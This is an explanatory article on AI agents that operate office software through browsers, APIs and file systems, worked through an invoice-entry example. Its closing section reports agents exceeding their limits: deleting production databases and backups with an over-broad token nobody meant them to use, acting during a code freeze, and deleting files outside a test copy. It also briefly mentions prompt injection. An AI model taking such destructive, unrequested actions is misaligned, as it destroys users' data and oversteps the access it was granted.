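# AI agents that operate existing software through browsers and file systems

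## How software is normally operated, and where an AI agent enters

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and continue until a task is done. Since October 2024, AI developers have released agents that do office work in software made for people, such as filling in web forms, editing spreadsheets, moving files and copying data between applications.

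Entering invoices is an ordinary office job. Suppliers send their invoices as PDFs, which collect in a folder. An employee in the accounts department opens each one and types the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amounts into the company's purchasing system, a web application she uses in her browser. The purchasing system is a system of record, meaning an application that holds the company's authoritative data. If the amount owed on a PDF differs from the amount in the purchasing system, the company pays the amount in the system. If the employee asks an agent to enter all the invoices in the folder, how the agent can do that depends on which means of access to the purchasing system it has.

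### Three ways into an application

People usually operate software through its graphical interface, which consists of windows, forms and buttons. The interface lets them do nearly everything the software's maker expects a user to do, and it includes checks such as a warning when an invoice number already exists. The maker decides which screens there are, and the customer's administrator decides what each account can do on them. For example, a clerk may have a button to save an invoice but none to approve a payment.

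An application programming interface (API) lets one program send another a structured request, such as to create an invoice with certain values, and get back a confirmation or an error, without having to interpret a screen. But an API offers only the operations its owner chose to expose, and only to callers with a credential, usually a key or token that an administrator issues.

Much office work also passes through files. Many business applications can export a table as a spreadsheet file and import one back. The application's maker decides which formats and kinds of record it accepts, while the company's file permissions determine who can open the folder where the files are kept. A program with access to that folder can work on the files without an API. But an exported file is a copy, so editing a list of invoices changes nothing in the purchasing system until someone imports the list.

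### Why the API often does not cover the job

A programmer with a free choice would usually use the API, but a given task may not have a usable one. *What are Claude computer use and ChatGPT Operator?* (Guinness, 2025), written for the automation company Zapier, gives an example from the travel site Kayak. Its ChatGPT add-on could look up flights through Kayak's API but could not book a flight or change the email address on the user's account, both of which the website allows.

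Gaps like this are normal, because somebody has to build, document, secure and maintain every operation in an API. Owners do that work where they expect enough demand from outside programs, and some withhold access or charge for it for commercial reasons. *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a long tail of business tools with no API or a restricted one. According to the paper, the problem is especially common in the older software at the core of large organisations, such as Epic (hospital records), SAP and Oracle (finance and operations). Zhou and colleagues write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in the start-ups that would fill the gap. All three vendors do publish APIs, so the complaint is probably about what those APIs cover and who may call them.

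In other cases the employee may have a login to another company's portal but no way to get API access from that company. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes clinics where a doctor recommends an MRI scan. The information the insurer needs may already be in the patient's record, but staff still have to find it and enter it in a separate portal. Accounts departments have the same problem when they collect invoices from suppliers' websites. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* lists this among the jobs that a browser could make easier to delegate.

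Even when a suitable API exists and the company has a key, someone still has to write and maintain the program that calls it. This is rarely worthwhile for a job that takes one clerk an hour a week.

### Scripted automation

Long before language models, companies used robotic process automation (RPA) to automate software that lacked an API. RPA replays a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes in the graphical interface. A developer records or writes the sequence once, for example to open the purchasing system, click "New invoice", copy values from the first two columns of a spreadsheet into the matching fields, and click "Save". The script then repeats these steps for every row.

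RPA's weakness is how a script finds buttons and fields. Each step refers to a position on the screen, a stored picture of a button or the internal name of a form field. When the vendor redesigns the page, the position is empty or the name has changed. The script then stops or, worse, continues and types the total into the tax field. An unexpected pop-up or an invoice in a new layout can cause the same failures. RPA therefore suited high-volume jobs on screens that rarely changed, and it needed people to repair the scripts.

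An agent chooses each step from what is currently on the screen. If "Save" has moved from the bottom of the form to the top, the model can find it there, as a clerk would. But an agent is less predictable than a script. Two runs of the same job may take different steps, and the model can misread a figure that a script would have copied exactly. In practice, the two kinds of automation overlap. Zhou and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the agents then available resembled advanced RPA more than autonomous systems, because they typically relied on intricate prompts and predefined workflows.

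### Model, harness and session

The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes the agent as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a screenshot, and updates its internal state h_t, which holds the relevant information from the task so far. It then chooses an action a_t to serve the user's goal g within a set of constraints c. The action changes the software, and the cycle starts again. In the invoice job, g is to enter the invoices, and c might include a ban on approving payments. The observation is always partial. For example, a screenshot of one form does not show that a colleague entered the same invoice a minute ago.

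The model only requests actions. The program around it, called the harness, sends it observations, carries out the actions it requests and enforces limits, and it can refuse a request. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 tools that Claude can call, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The developer's own application runs every call in an environment that the developer controls. This arrangement dates from the first release. The programmer Simon Willison noted that day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), that Anthropic did not supply a computer for the model to use. The developer provided one and sent the model text and screenshots of its current state.

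Besides screen tools, a harness can give the model direct connections to other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections. An application's owner or a third party runs a server that lists and describes the available operations, and any agent that supports the standard can call them. AI products tend to call these connections "connectors" or "plugins". The server usually relies on an ordinary API, so MCP saves the work of building a custom integration for each agent but does not add operations that the application's owner never exposed.

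To act in a web application, an agent needs a session. When a user signs in, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to identify her account. Anyone with a copy of the cookie may be able to act as that user, so OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advises administrators to have staff treat cookie and session files as sensitive data. An agent can get a session by working in the user's own browser, where she is already signed in. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for such tasks. The agent can also use a separate browser. Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* describes one in which the user signs in again or imports her cookies.

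Either way, the agent has inherited authority, the permissions it gets by running as its user, whether or not the task needs them. If the employee's account can change a supplier's bank details, an agent in her session can change them too, even if she asked only for data entry. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. The effect of clicking "Confirm", for example, depends on whose account is logged in. Similarly, a program running under the employee's account can normally open any file she can. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, narrows this authority. Inherited authority matters when the model makes a mistake, and also when text in a document steers the agent away from its user's wishes, which researchers call prompt injection.

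### The invoice job by each route

Through the graphical interface, the agent reads a PDF, opens the purchasing system in a signed-in browser, clicks "New invoice", types in each value, checks the form and saves it, then starts on the next PDF. This requires neither the vendor's cooperation nor a programmer, but it takes many steps per invoice. Through the API, the agent reads the PDFs the same way, then sends one request per invoice. This works only if the vendor's API, or an MCP server built on it, supports creating invoices and an administrator has issued a credential. Through files, the agent writes a table with one row per invoice, perhaps with a short program, and saves it in a format the purchasing system imports. The employee then checks the file and uploads it, or the agent uploads it through the browser.

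The routes also fail differently. Chen and colleagues observe that mouse and keyboard actions work on almost any visible interface but depend on precise aim and timing, so a small error in the coordinates makes the agent click the wrong thing. Commands and API calls combine many such steps into one, which often makes the work faster and easier to log but also makes each mistake more consequential. A misplaced click might spoil one invoice, while two swapped columns in an import file could spoil two hundred. A single click can still do serious damage, though, if it confirms a deletion.

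Current products combine the routes. In March 2026, Anthropic brought computer use to its consumer products, letting Claude operate software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Claude first tried connectors to services such as Slack or Google Calendar. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic’s Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks* (2026), it controlled the browser when no connector existed.

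### From October 2024 to late 2026

The first general release came on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented it as a shift from building a specific tool for each task to teaching the model general computer skills, and called the feature experimental and error-prone. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a preview for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a virtual computer and, according to Guinness, returned control to the user for logins, payment details and the puzzles websites use to block bots.

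Later in 2025 OpenAI merged Operator with its research tool, Deep Research, to make ChatGPT agent. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes the agent's virtual computer, which gave the model a text browser, a visual browser, a command line and API connections, all sharing one state. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an extension that put Claude inside Chrome. In October OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with an agent mode in preview for paying users.

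File-based agents reached office workers through programming tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already edited files and ran commands for software developers. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which Willison concluded was essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a file-system sandbox already set up. On 23 March 2026 Anthropic added computer use to Cowork and Claude Code as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview*, 2026).

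By the summer both companies were combining the routes in one product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), published on 9 July, introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can use plugins and, in the desktop app, local files, a built-in browser and computer use. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into this desktop app and scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, ten months after launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, called the move more of a reshuffle than a retreat, since the new app has its own browser and a second one on OpenAI's servers for remote tasks.

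Anthropic moved in the same direction in August, when it made computer use generally available to developers. It also added a browser tool that reads a page's structure as well as the screenshot, according to its *Build production agents with computer use*. On 26 August it gave Cowork its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* recommended this browser for uses including "a portal that has no connector".

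Several of these names have been retired or are being phased out. Operator and Atlas no longer exist as separate products, and OpenAI's office agent in late 2026 is ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also offers Codex for programmers and a Chrome extension for people who want to stay in their own browser. Anthropic is merging Cowork and its chat product into a single product called Claude. According to *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's page for its browser extension, the change is under way for Pro and Max subscribers. Team and Enterprise organisations that have not switched on the combined version still have Cowork under its old name.

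## Operating a web application through the browser

With any of these products, an agent in a web application repeats the same cycle of observation and action, capturing the page again for each observation. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived much the same workflow from 40 research papers and 68 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### One full cycle

*Browser use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its browser tool, shows the developer's application sending the model the user's task and a list of tools. By default the list has 27 tools, including ones to open an address, read the page, take a screenshot, click, type, scroll, fill in a form field and switch tabs. The developer can enable four more, which upload files, run JavaScript in the page, read the browser's error console and read its network log.

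In Anthropic's example, the user asks how to get started with a product. The first request doesn't include a view of any page, so Claude replies with two calls, one to open the product's documentation and one to list the page's interactive elements. The harness runs both and returns the open tab's title and address, along with a list of links, buttons and text boxes, each with a reference, such as ref_2 for the "Getting started" link. Claude can then request a click on ref_2 without seeing a screenshot of the page.

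Google's Gemini models work from screenshots, the first of which the harness includes in its initial request. The model replies with an action, its coordinates and a short statement of intent, for example that it is clicking the search box to type a destination. A separate safety system may attach a decision to the reply that blocks the action or requires the user's confirmation. After carrying out the action, the harness sends back a new screenshot and the page's current address.

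OpenAI's computer tool also relies on screenshots and offers nine actions: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press keys, type, wait and take a screenshot. The developer writes action handlers, which map each requested action to the controls of a particular browser or operating system. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write a short program that operates the browser. The harness runs the program in an isolated environment and returns its output, including any screenshots. The program can contain loops and conditions, so filling in ten fields can take fewer than ten exchanges with the model.

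Claude can also request several actions in one turn, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The harness runs these in order and stops at the first failure. It marks the remaining actions as not executed, because Claude planned them assuming the earlier ones would work. Claude usually ends the batch with a screenshot or a fresh reading of the page.

The history grows with every cycle, and screenshots take up most of it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) estimates each at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process text and images. A model that can hold 200,000 tokens may run out of room in well under 100 screenshots. Harnesses therefore drop old screenshots or replace the history with a summary. Anthropic's suggested summary keeps the user's instructions word for word and records which items are finished,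 which remain and which approaches have failed. If the summary omits this record partway through a folder of invoices, the agent may skip some or enter them twice.

The history covers only the conversation. OpenAI warns that continuing it does not restore the browser session or the login, so the harness has to keep the browser open between requests. The cycle ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action, or when the harness reaches a limit, which is 20 responses in one of OpenAI's sample programs.

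### Screenshots and page structure

A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person would see it, including layout, colours, images and greyed-out buttons. It leaves out whatever is below the visible part of the page, and small print can become illegible when the harness shrinks the image to fit the model's size limit. Anthropic's tools include a zoom action that returns an enlarged view of one region.

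Some controls, such as drop-down menus, may open in a separate window that a screenshot of the page does not include. Anthropic notes that the model then appears to be failing at the task when it cannot see the menu. *How we built OWL, the new architecture behind our ChatGPT‑based browser, Atlas* (Rockot and Goodger, 2025) describes OpenAI's solution in its own browser. In agent mode, Atlas pasted these menus into the page image at the right coordinates, so the model received everything in one frame.

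Page structure is the browser's internal description of the page. Browsers keep a full version, the document object model (DOM), and derive from it a shorter accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. An agent usually gets the tree as text. For a form in the purchasing system, part of it might look like this:

```
combobox "Supplier" [ref_6]
textbox "Invoice number" [ref_7]
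textbox "Invoice date" [ref_8]
button "Save" [ref_12]
button "Save and submit" [ref_13]
```

The tree's text is exact, so the model cannot mistake a 3 for an 8 as it might in a blurred image. The harness can also include elements outside the visible area. But the tree's quality depends on the website's code. If the programmers never labelled an icon, the tree may list a button without a name. It often has nothing useful on content that the page draws as a picture, such as some charts and design tools, or on material embedded from another site. Anthropic also lists remote-desktop windows among the gaps. Some companies give staff access to old desktop software through such a window in the browser, and its page structure may contain no buttons or fields.

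Playwright's *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for a widely used browser-automation library, rates page structure as cheaper, faster, more precise and more reliable than screenshots. It is describing its own default, and the cost advantage depends on the page. The number of tokens Anthropic counts for an image is

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels comes to 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens, however much is on the page. The length of the tree depends on how many elements the page has. Anthropic says that for a typical page it often costs less than a screenshot, but it also tells developers to cap the text at 50,000 characters. At about four characters per token, a tree of that length would cost some 12,500 tokens, or ten such screenshots. On large pages the model can ask for only the elements a user can operate, or for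 one part of the page.

Of the 68 GitHub projects that Wu and colleagues examined, 67.7% could give the model a text description of the page and 39.8% could give it screenshots; some could do both. Using both makes sense for office work, since the text gives exact values and the screenshots show whether anything looks wrong.

### How the model finds a button

Given a screenshot, the model finds the button in the image and replies with the coordinates of a point on it. The image is often smaller than the screen, so the harness has to convert these to screen coordinates. If the screen is 2560 pixels wide and the screenshot is 1280, the harness multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 2560/1280, and it scales the vertical coordinate by the ratio of the heights. If both ratios are 2, a button at (610, 340) in the image is at (1220, 680) on the screen. Google's models give coordinates on a 1,000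 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the image. On a page 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, their point (450, 120) becomes (648, 108).

Agents click less accurately when the target is small. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 by 720. In Anthropic's internal tests, the Claude models of spring 2026 reliably clicked ordinary buttons and input fields at suitable resolutions but had trouble with checkboxes, small icons and drop-down arrows. Drawing a coordinate grid over the screenshot or cutting it into tiles did not consistently help. Anthropic had more success keeping screenshots within the size limit, placing the instruction before the image, and using the keyboard for tiny targets.

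When the model is given the page's structure, it uses the labels and types of elements to find the one the task needs, then replies with that element's reference. The harness records which element each reference belongs to, so it can operate the right one even if the layout has shifted. The model can also describe what it wants, such as "search field", and get back up to 20 matching elements. Anthropic's tool has an action that sets a form field's value directly, so the model doesn't have to open a drop-down menu and click an option.

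A reference is valid only until the page changes substantially or the tab moves to another page. If the model uses an old reference after that, the harness should return an error, and the model reads the page again to get new references. Anthropic tells developers not to renumber elements while the model still has the old references, since ref_12 could then refer to a different button without any warning.

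An agent can switch between the two methods from one click to the next. Claude, for example, can use references for a form and coordinates for a chart on the same page. In most of the projects Wu and colleagues examined (83.8%), fixed rules turn the model's decision into a browser operation. The rest use a language model for this step too, which makes them more flexible on complicated pages but adds another possible source of error.

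A harness can also check a click before making it. One of OpenAI's sample programs allows clicks on only one control. It looks up that control's current position when the model requests a click and again just before clicking, and it refuses if the requested point is outside the control.

### Where the browser runs

The same cycle can run in a browser on the user's computer or on a server. The browser's location determines where the signed-in session is kept and which company receives the pages.

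One option is for the user to adopt a browser built by the AI developer, as Atlas was. Her session is in her browser profile on her computer. The model runs on the developer's servers, so each page image it works from has to be sent there, but her cookies can stay on her computer. Rockot and Goodger describe two precautions in Atlas. The browser sent the agent's clicks and keystrokes only to the web page, so they could not trigger the browser's own keyboard shortcuts. The user could also have the agent work signed out, in a temporary session whose cookies Atlas discarded at the end. This suits comparing prices on public websites, but an agent that enters invoices has to be signed in.

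An extension also keeps the session in the user's existing browser profile. The side panel of Claude in Chrome reads the current tab, and Anthropic says Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the panel. Everything visible in that tab can therefore leave the machine, including details unrelated to the task. If the user opens the panel on a list of suppliers, for example, the screenshot may include the suppliers' bank details.

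The third arrangement is a remote browser on the AI developer's servers, as with Operator in 2025. The user signs in there or transfers her cookies, so the live session is on the developer's machine. Her computer sends the task, the sign-in details and any files the job needs, while the web pages go directly from the site to the remote browser. The agent can carry on after she closes her laptop, but it may be unable to reach a purchasing system that accepts connections only from the office network.

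Companies that build their own agents can also choose where the browser runs. With Anthropic's browser tool, the session, downloads and uploaded files stay in the company's own environment, and Anthropic receives only the screenshots, page text and tab details that the harness returns. OpenAI's guide covers a similar arrangement and lists outside firms that rent out browsers and desktops. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) shows an agent operating a browser on a rented Linux desktop. Two outside companies then handle the data, and each has its own rules on how long it keeps it.

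### Entering one invoice

Suppose the agent has already read the first PDF, invoice 4471 from a supplier called Harlow Print. The invoice is dated 3 November 2026 and lists a net amount of €1,000, tax of €210 and a total of €1,210. The clerk is signed in to the purchasing system, and the harness gives the agent both the page structure and screenshots. The supplier and the form are invented, but Anthropic's browser tool supports all the actions in this example.

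| Step | Observation | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice list has a search box and a "New invoice" button. | Search for 4471. | There are no results, so nobody has entered this invoice yet. |
| 2 | The "New invoice" button has the reference ref_14. | Click ref_14. | The tab's title changes and an empty form loads. |
| 3 | The "Supplier" field suggests names as the user types. | Type "Harlow", wait, and pick "Harlow Print Ltd" over "Harlow Paper Ltd". | The tax number on the form matches the one on the PDF. |
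| 4 | The fields for number, date, net amount and tax are empty. | Set all four in one batch. | A new reading of the form shows the right values, and the total is €1,210. |
| 5 | The form has two similar buttons, "Save" and "Save and submit". | Click "Save" by its reference. | A screenshot shows a red message that the cost centre is missing. The system has not saved the invoice. |
| 6 | The "Cost centre" field offers a list of departments. | Choose the department in the clerk's instructions and click "Save" again. | A confirmation appears, and a search for 4471 finds one invoice with the right total. |

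In steps 3 and 4, the agent compares the form with the PDF, which the purchasing system cannot do. The system's checks catch an empty field but not a plausible wrong value. In step 6, choosing any department in the list would make the red message disappear. If the clerk has not specified a department in her instructions, the agent should ask her.

Even this simple invoice takes at least six exchanges between the model and the harness, so a folder of 200 would take more than a thousand. The agent can reduce that number by batching independent actions, such as filling in the four fields of step 4 in one exchange. Step 3 is harder to batch because the agent has to read the suggestions before it can pick one.

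### Ordinary failures

The most visible failure is a click on the wrong element, and the pattern of misses usually indicates the cause. If every click is off in the same direction, the harness is probably applying the screenshot's coordinates to a screen of a different size. If clicks land just outside the target, the target may be too small or the image may have lost detail. If the agent presses a different button, the instruction may fit more than one, and Anthropic suggests adding a position or colour, as in "the blue button at the bottom right". Element references prevent aiming errors, but the model can still choose "Save and submit" when the clerk wanted "Save".

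An agent can easily miss an error message. After a click, the harness may confirm only that it clicked, not that the application accepted the form. The error might be at the top of a long page while the screenshot shows the bottom. Sending actions in batches makes this worse. A batch stops only when the harness detects a failure, and it doesn't count a click on empty space as one, so the text that follows goes into whichever field was active before. The remedy is to check the outcome in the application. OpenAI's sample programs do this in code. One reads the finished page and reports success only if the page contains the expected confirmation, regardless of the model's output.

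*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents rarely detected that an early step was wrong and instead looped or ran out of steps. In the invoice job, an agent that picked the wrong supplier in step 3 might try one tax code after another to clear an error that only changing the supplier would fix.

Dialogs interrupt a planned sequence. A cookie notice can cover the form, or the purchasing system can display an inactivity warning and sign the user out if nobody responds. Playwright's guidance is to deal with an open dialog before attempting anything else. An operating system dialog, such as the file picker, may not appear in the page's structure or screenshot. Anthropic's optional upload tool avoids the file picker by attaching the file directly to the form.

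Repeated submission is the failure most likely to cost the company money. The agent clicks "Save", the system is slow, and the next screenshot shows the same form. If the agent assumes the click failed and tries again, the system may record two invoices. A warning about duplicate numbers would catch this, but not every form has one. It helps to wait for the page to load. Google's sample code waits up to five seconds, then pauses for another second before taking the next screenshot. After a timeout, the server may still have saved the invoice without the confirmation reaching the browser, so the agent should search for the invoice number, as in step 1, before trying again.

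A web page can change after an agent looks at it but before the agent clicks. For example, an advert that loads late can cover the button. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the page again immediately before each action and cancelling the action if anything relevant has changed.

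## Working through files and commands

An agent that edits files and runs commands needs access to a folder and a way to run programs, and it gets the results back as text. It can't click the wrong button, doesn't have to wait for pages to load, and can process two hundred invoices with one short script. But it doesn't get the warnings that a form in the software's interface would show.

### What the user grants

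In Claude Cowork, the user connects a folder on her computer, and Claude can read, change and permanently delete the files in it. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude works in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers and reaches the folder through the desktop app, which has to stay open. If the user connects a folder of invoices, Anthropic's servers therefore process every invoice Claude opens.

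OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can also run on the user's own computer. The user opens a local folder in the desktop app, and *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises granting access only to the files the task needs. OpenAI may still store messages and task context in the cloud. The web and mobile versions cannot open local folders directly, so users have to add the files.

Access to a folder normally includes all its subfolders, so the choice of folder matters. In one edition of Claude Desktop for companies, administrators can list the folders that employees may attach and make some of them read-only. Anthropic tells them not to list the home folder, because it holds the keys that log the user in to other computers. The app also checks where a path leads before allowing it, so a link inside a permitted folder does not give access to the rest of the disk. For the invoice job, an administrator could make the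 folder of PDFs read-only and give the agent a second folder for its results.

Coding agents often start with more access. Claude Code gets access to the folder where the user starts it and can run any command they could, which in practice can give it access to their whole account. Codex has narrower defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the current workspace and blocks its commands from using the network.

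Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which the agent runs under its own account and asks for access to the user's files, rather than inheriting the user's permissions. One setting covers Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos together, so a clerk who wants to share one folder of invoices also has to share her photos.

### How the agent uses a folder

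Anthropic divides Claude Code's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, and the same division fits work on office files. The agent first lists the folder's contents and searches for relevant text. A search for a supplier's name returns only the matching lines, so the model does not have to read every document in full. The agent then opens a few files to learn how they are laid out.

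To make a small change, the agent can replace one passage in a text file. For a larger job, it usually writes a short program, runs it and reads the output. If the program fails, the error message often identifies the line that caused the failure, which is more information than the agent would get from a screenshot of an unchanged form. The agent corrects the program and runs it again. Once the program works, it treats every row of data the same way, which prevents slips of attention but also repeats any misunderstanding in every row.

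Commands can reach systems outside the folder. A command is a line of text that starts a program, and some programs send requests to an API over the internet. Many cloud services supply a command-line program for this. An agent can also read a service's documentation and write the request itself, without a ready-made connector. It still needs a credential, but developers often keep credentials in files on their computers, where an agent with broad access can find them.

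The service may not be able to distinguish the agent from any other caller. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, checks the credential and carries out the request, whether it comes from a person, a scheduled script or an agent. The credential's scope limits what the caller can do. Railway issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project, and a project token can be narrowed further to one environment, such as the test copy. A purchasing system with similar controls could issue a token that can only create draft invoices.

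### Changing a spreadsheet without Excel

A modern Excel file is a compressed archive of smaller files, most of them structured text. They include one for each sheet and one for the formatting. The format is public, and programmers have written free libraries that read and write it, so a script can change a cell without Excel installed. Word and PowerPoint files work in much the same way.

In October 2025, an analyst at Citrix, which sells software for delivering desktop applications to employees, had Claude edit a spreadsheet. Claude changed formulas and formatting, added a sheet and returned the file in thirty seconds. The analyst concluded that for most routine work an AI system needs the data but not the application. The analyst also listed substantial exceptions, including proprietary file formats, business rules stored in macros (small programs inside a document) and work that depends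 on precise layout.

The agent also loses some things Excel does in the background. A workbook can restrict a column to dates or to a list of approved suppliers, but Excel applies that rule when somebody types into a cell. A script can write an unapproved supplier, such as "Harlo Print", in the column, and the saved file will contain both the rule and the value that breaks it.

When an agent edits a spreadsheet with a script, the formula results can go out of date. Excel stores each formula together with its last calculated result. If a cell adds up 200 invoice amounts and a script corrects three of them, the stored total will be wrong until something recalculates the workbook. Some libraries save the file without a stored total. Excel will usually recalculate when someone opens the file, but a file preview, or another script that reads only stored results, may show the old total or none.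 The agent can run a spreadsheet program in its own environment to recalculate the file, or add up the amounts separately and compare the result with the stored total.

Shared documents are harder still. If a colleague has the workbook open, the agent's copy may lack her latest changes, and saving it can overwrite her work or leave two conflicting files. A native Google Sheet is stored on Google's servers, so there is no ordinary spreadsheet file to edit. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*, Google files need a connected Google app, and updating a workbook that is open in Excel needs an add-in. OpenAI advises users to say what must stay unchanged, such as formulas or layout, and to check the formulas and charts before relying on the file.

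Editing errors can build up unnoticed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on *DELEGATE-52*, a set of long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. After 20 interactions, the best models of spring 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the document's content. The errors were few but severe, and nothing flagged them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the figure is probably out of date. The result is still a good reason to have the agent use a script to change only the cells it needs to, and then compare the new file with the old one.

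### The invoice job with files

Suppose the clerk's folder contains 203 files. The agent lists them and finds two exact copies and a delivery note, which leaves 200 invoices. A script can extract the text from most of them. Twelve are scans, so the model has to read them as images, and it marks those rows for the clerk to check.

The agent builds a table with one row per invoice. The columns hold the supplier, tax number, invoice number, date, net amount, tax and total, plus the name of the PDF so that the clerk can trace any figure back. It then tests each row:

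net + tax = total

Checking that the net amount and tax add up to the total finds most misread digits, but it misses swapped columns. For the invoice from Harlow Print, €1,000 + €210 and €210 + €1,000 both come to €1,210. The agent catches the swap by checking the tax against the tax rate. At 21%, a net amount of €210 should carry €44.10 of tax, but the swapped row shows €1,000. The agent also compares the number of rows with the number of invoices, in case the script skipped one. To find invoices that somebody has already entered, it needs a list exported from the purchasing system.

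All these tests run on 200 rows as easily as on one. However, the agent wrote both the table and the tests, so both can contain the same misunderstanding. If it mistook the due date for the invoice date, the arithmetic would still be right. The clerk can catch that by comparing ten random rows with the PDFs, since this kind of error appears in nearly every row. She is more likely to miss scattered errors. If one row in twenty is wrong, a random sample of ten will include no wrong rows about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

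The agent then saves the table in the format that the purchasing system imports. In the process, a spreadsheet program may turn invoice number 00471 into 471, and an import set to American dates will read 03/11/2026 as 11 March when 3 November was meant. Importing five rows first exposes most such problems with little effort.

The purchasing system applies its own rules again during the import. If it shows a preview, it may reject rows without a cost centre, as the browser form did. The clerk or the agent should import the invoices as drafts if the system allows it, then compare their number and combined total with the table. Most of the work no longer increases with the number of invoices, and the clerk can focus on the scans and the rejected rows.

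### Accidents without an attacker

Working through files and commands is attractive because it is fast, but that speed also lets an agent destroy data quickly. In late April 2026 PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost the live database its customers depended on. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single API call.

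Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, confirms the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent had treated it as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to the entire account, far more than the job required. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API carried the deletion out immediately.

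The outage lasted 30 hours. Crane first wrote that his company was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, later confirmed to Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the model wrote it afterwards to answer his question. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane placed more blame on the surrounding systems. He objected to an API that deleted a volume without confirmation, backups kept on the same volume as the data, and tokens that worked across environments. Railway has an interest in how people divide the blame, but it changed the API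 and agreed that the token's access was too broad.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his posts, that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

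The case closest to ordinary office work is from 4 November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware also covered the loss in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

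Sometimes an agent deletes the wrong files because it mistakes one location for another. In September 2026 a user alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although he had told it to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that follows a junction out of the test copy can delete the originals. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a month earlier an agent had mistaken a developer's home folder for a temporary backup.

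These cases became public because someone lost a lot of data, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Smaller losses probably attract less notice. For example, a script that saves its results as "invoices.xlsx" can replace an existing file of that name. Cowork requires the user's permission before Claude permanently deletes a file, but overwriting a file may destroy the same content without any step that looks like a deletion.

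### What can be undone

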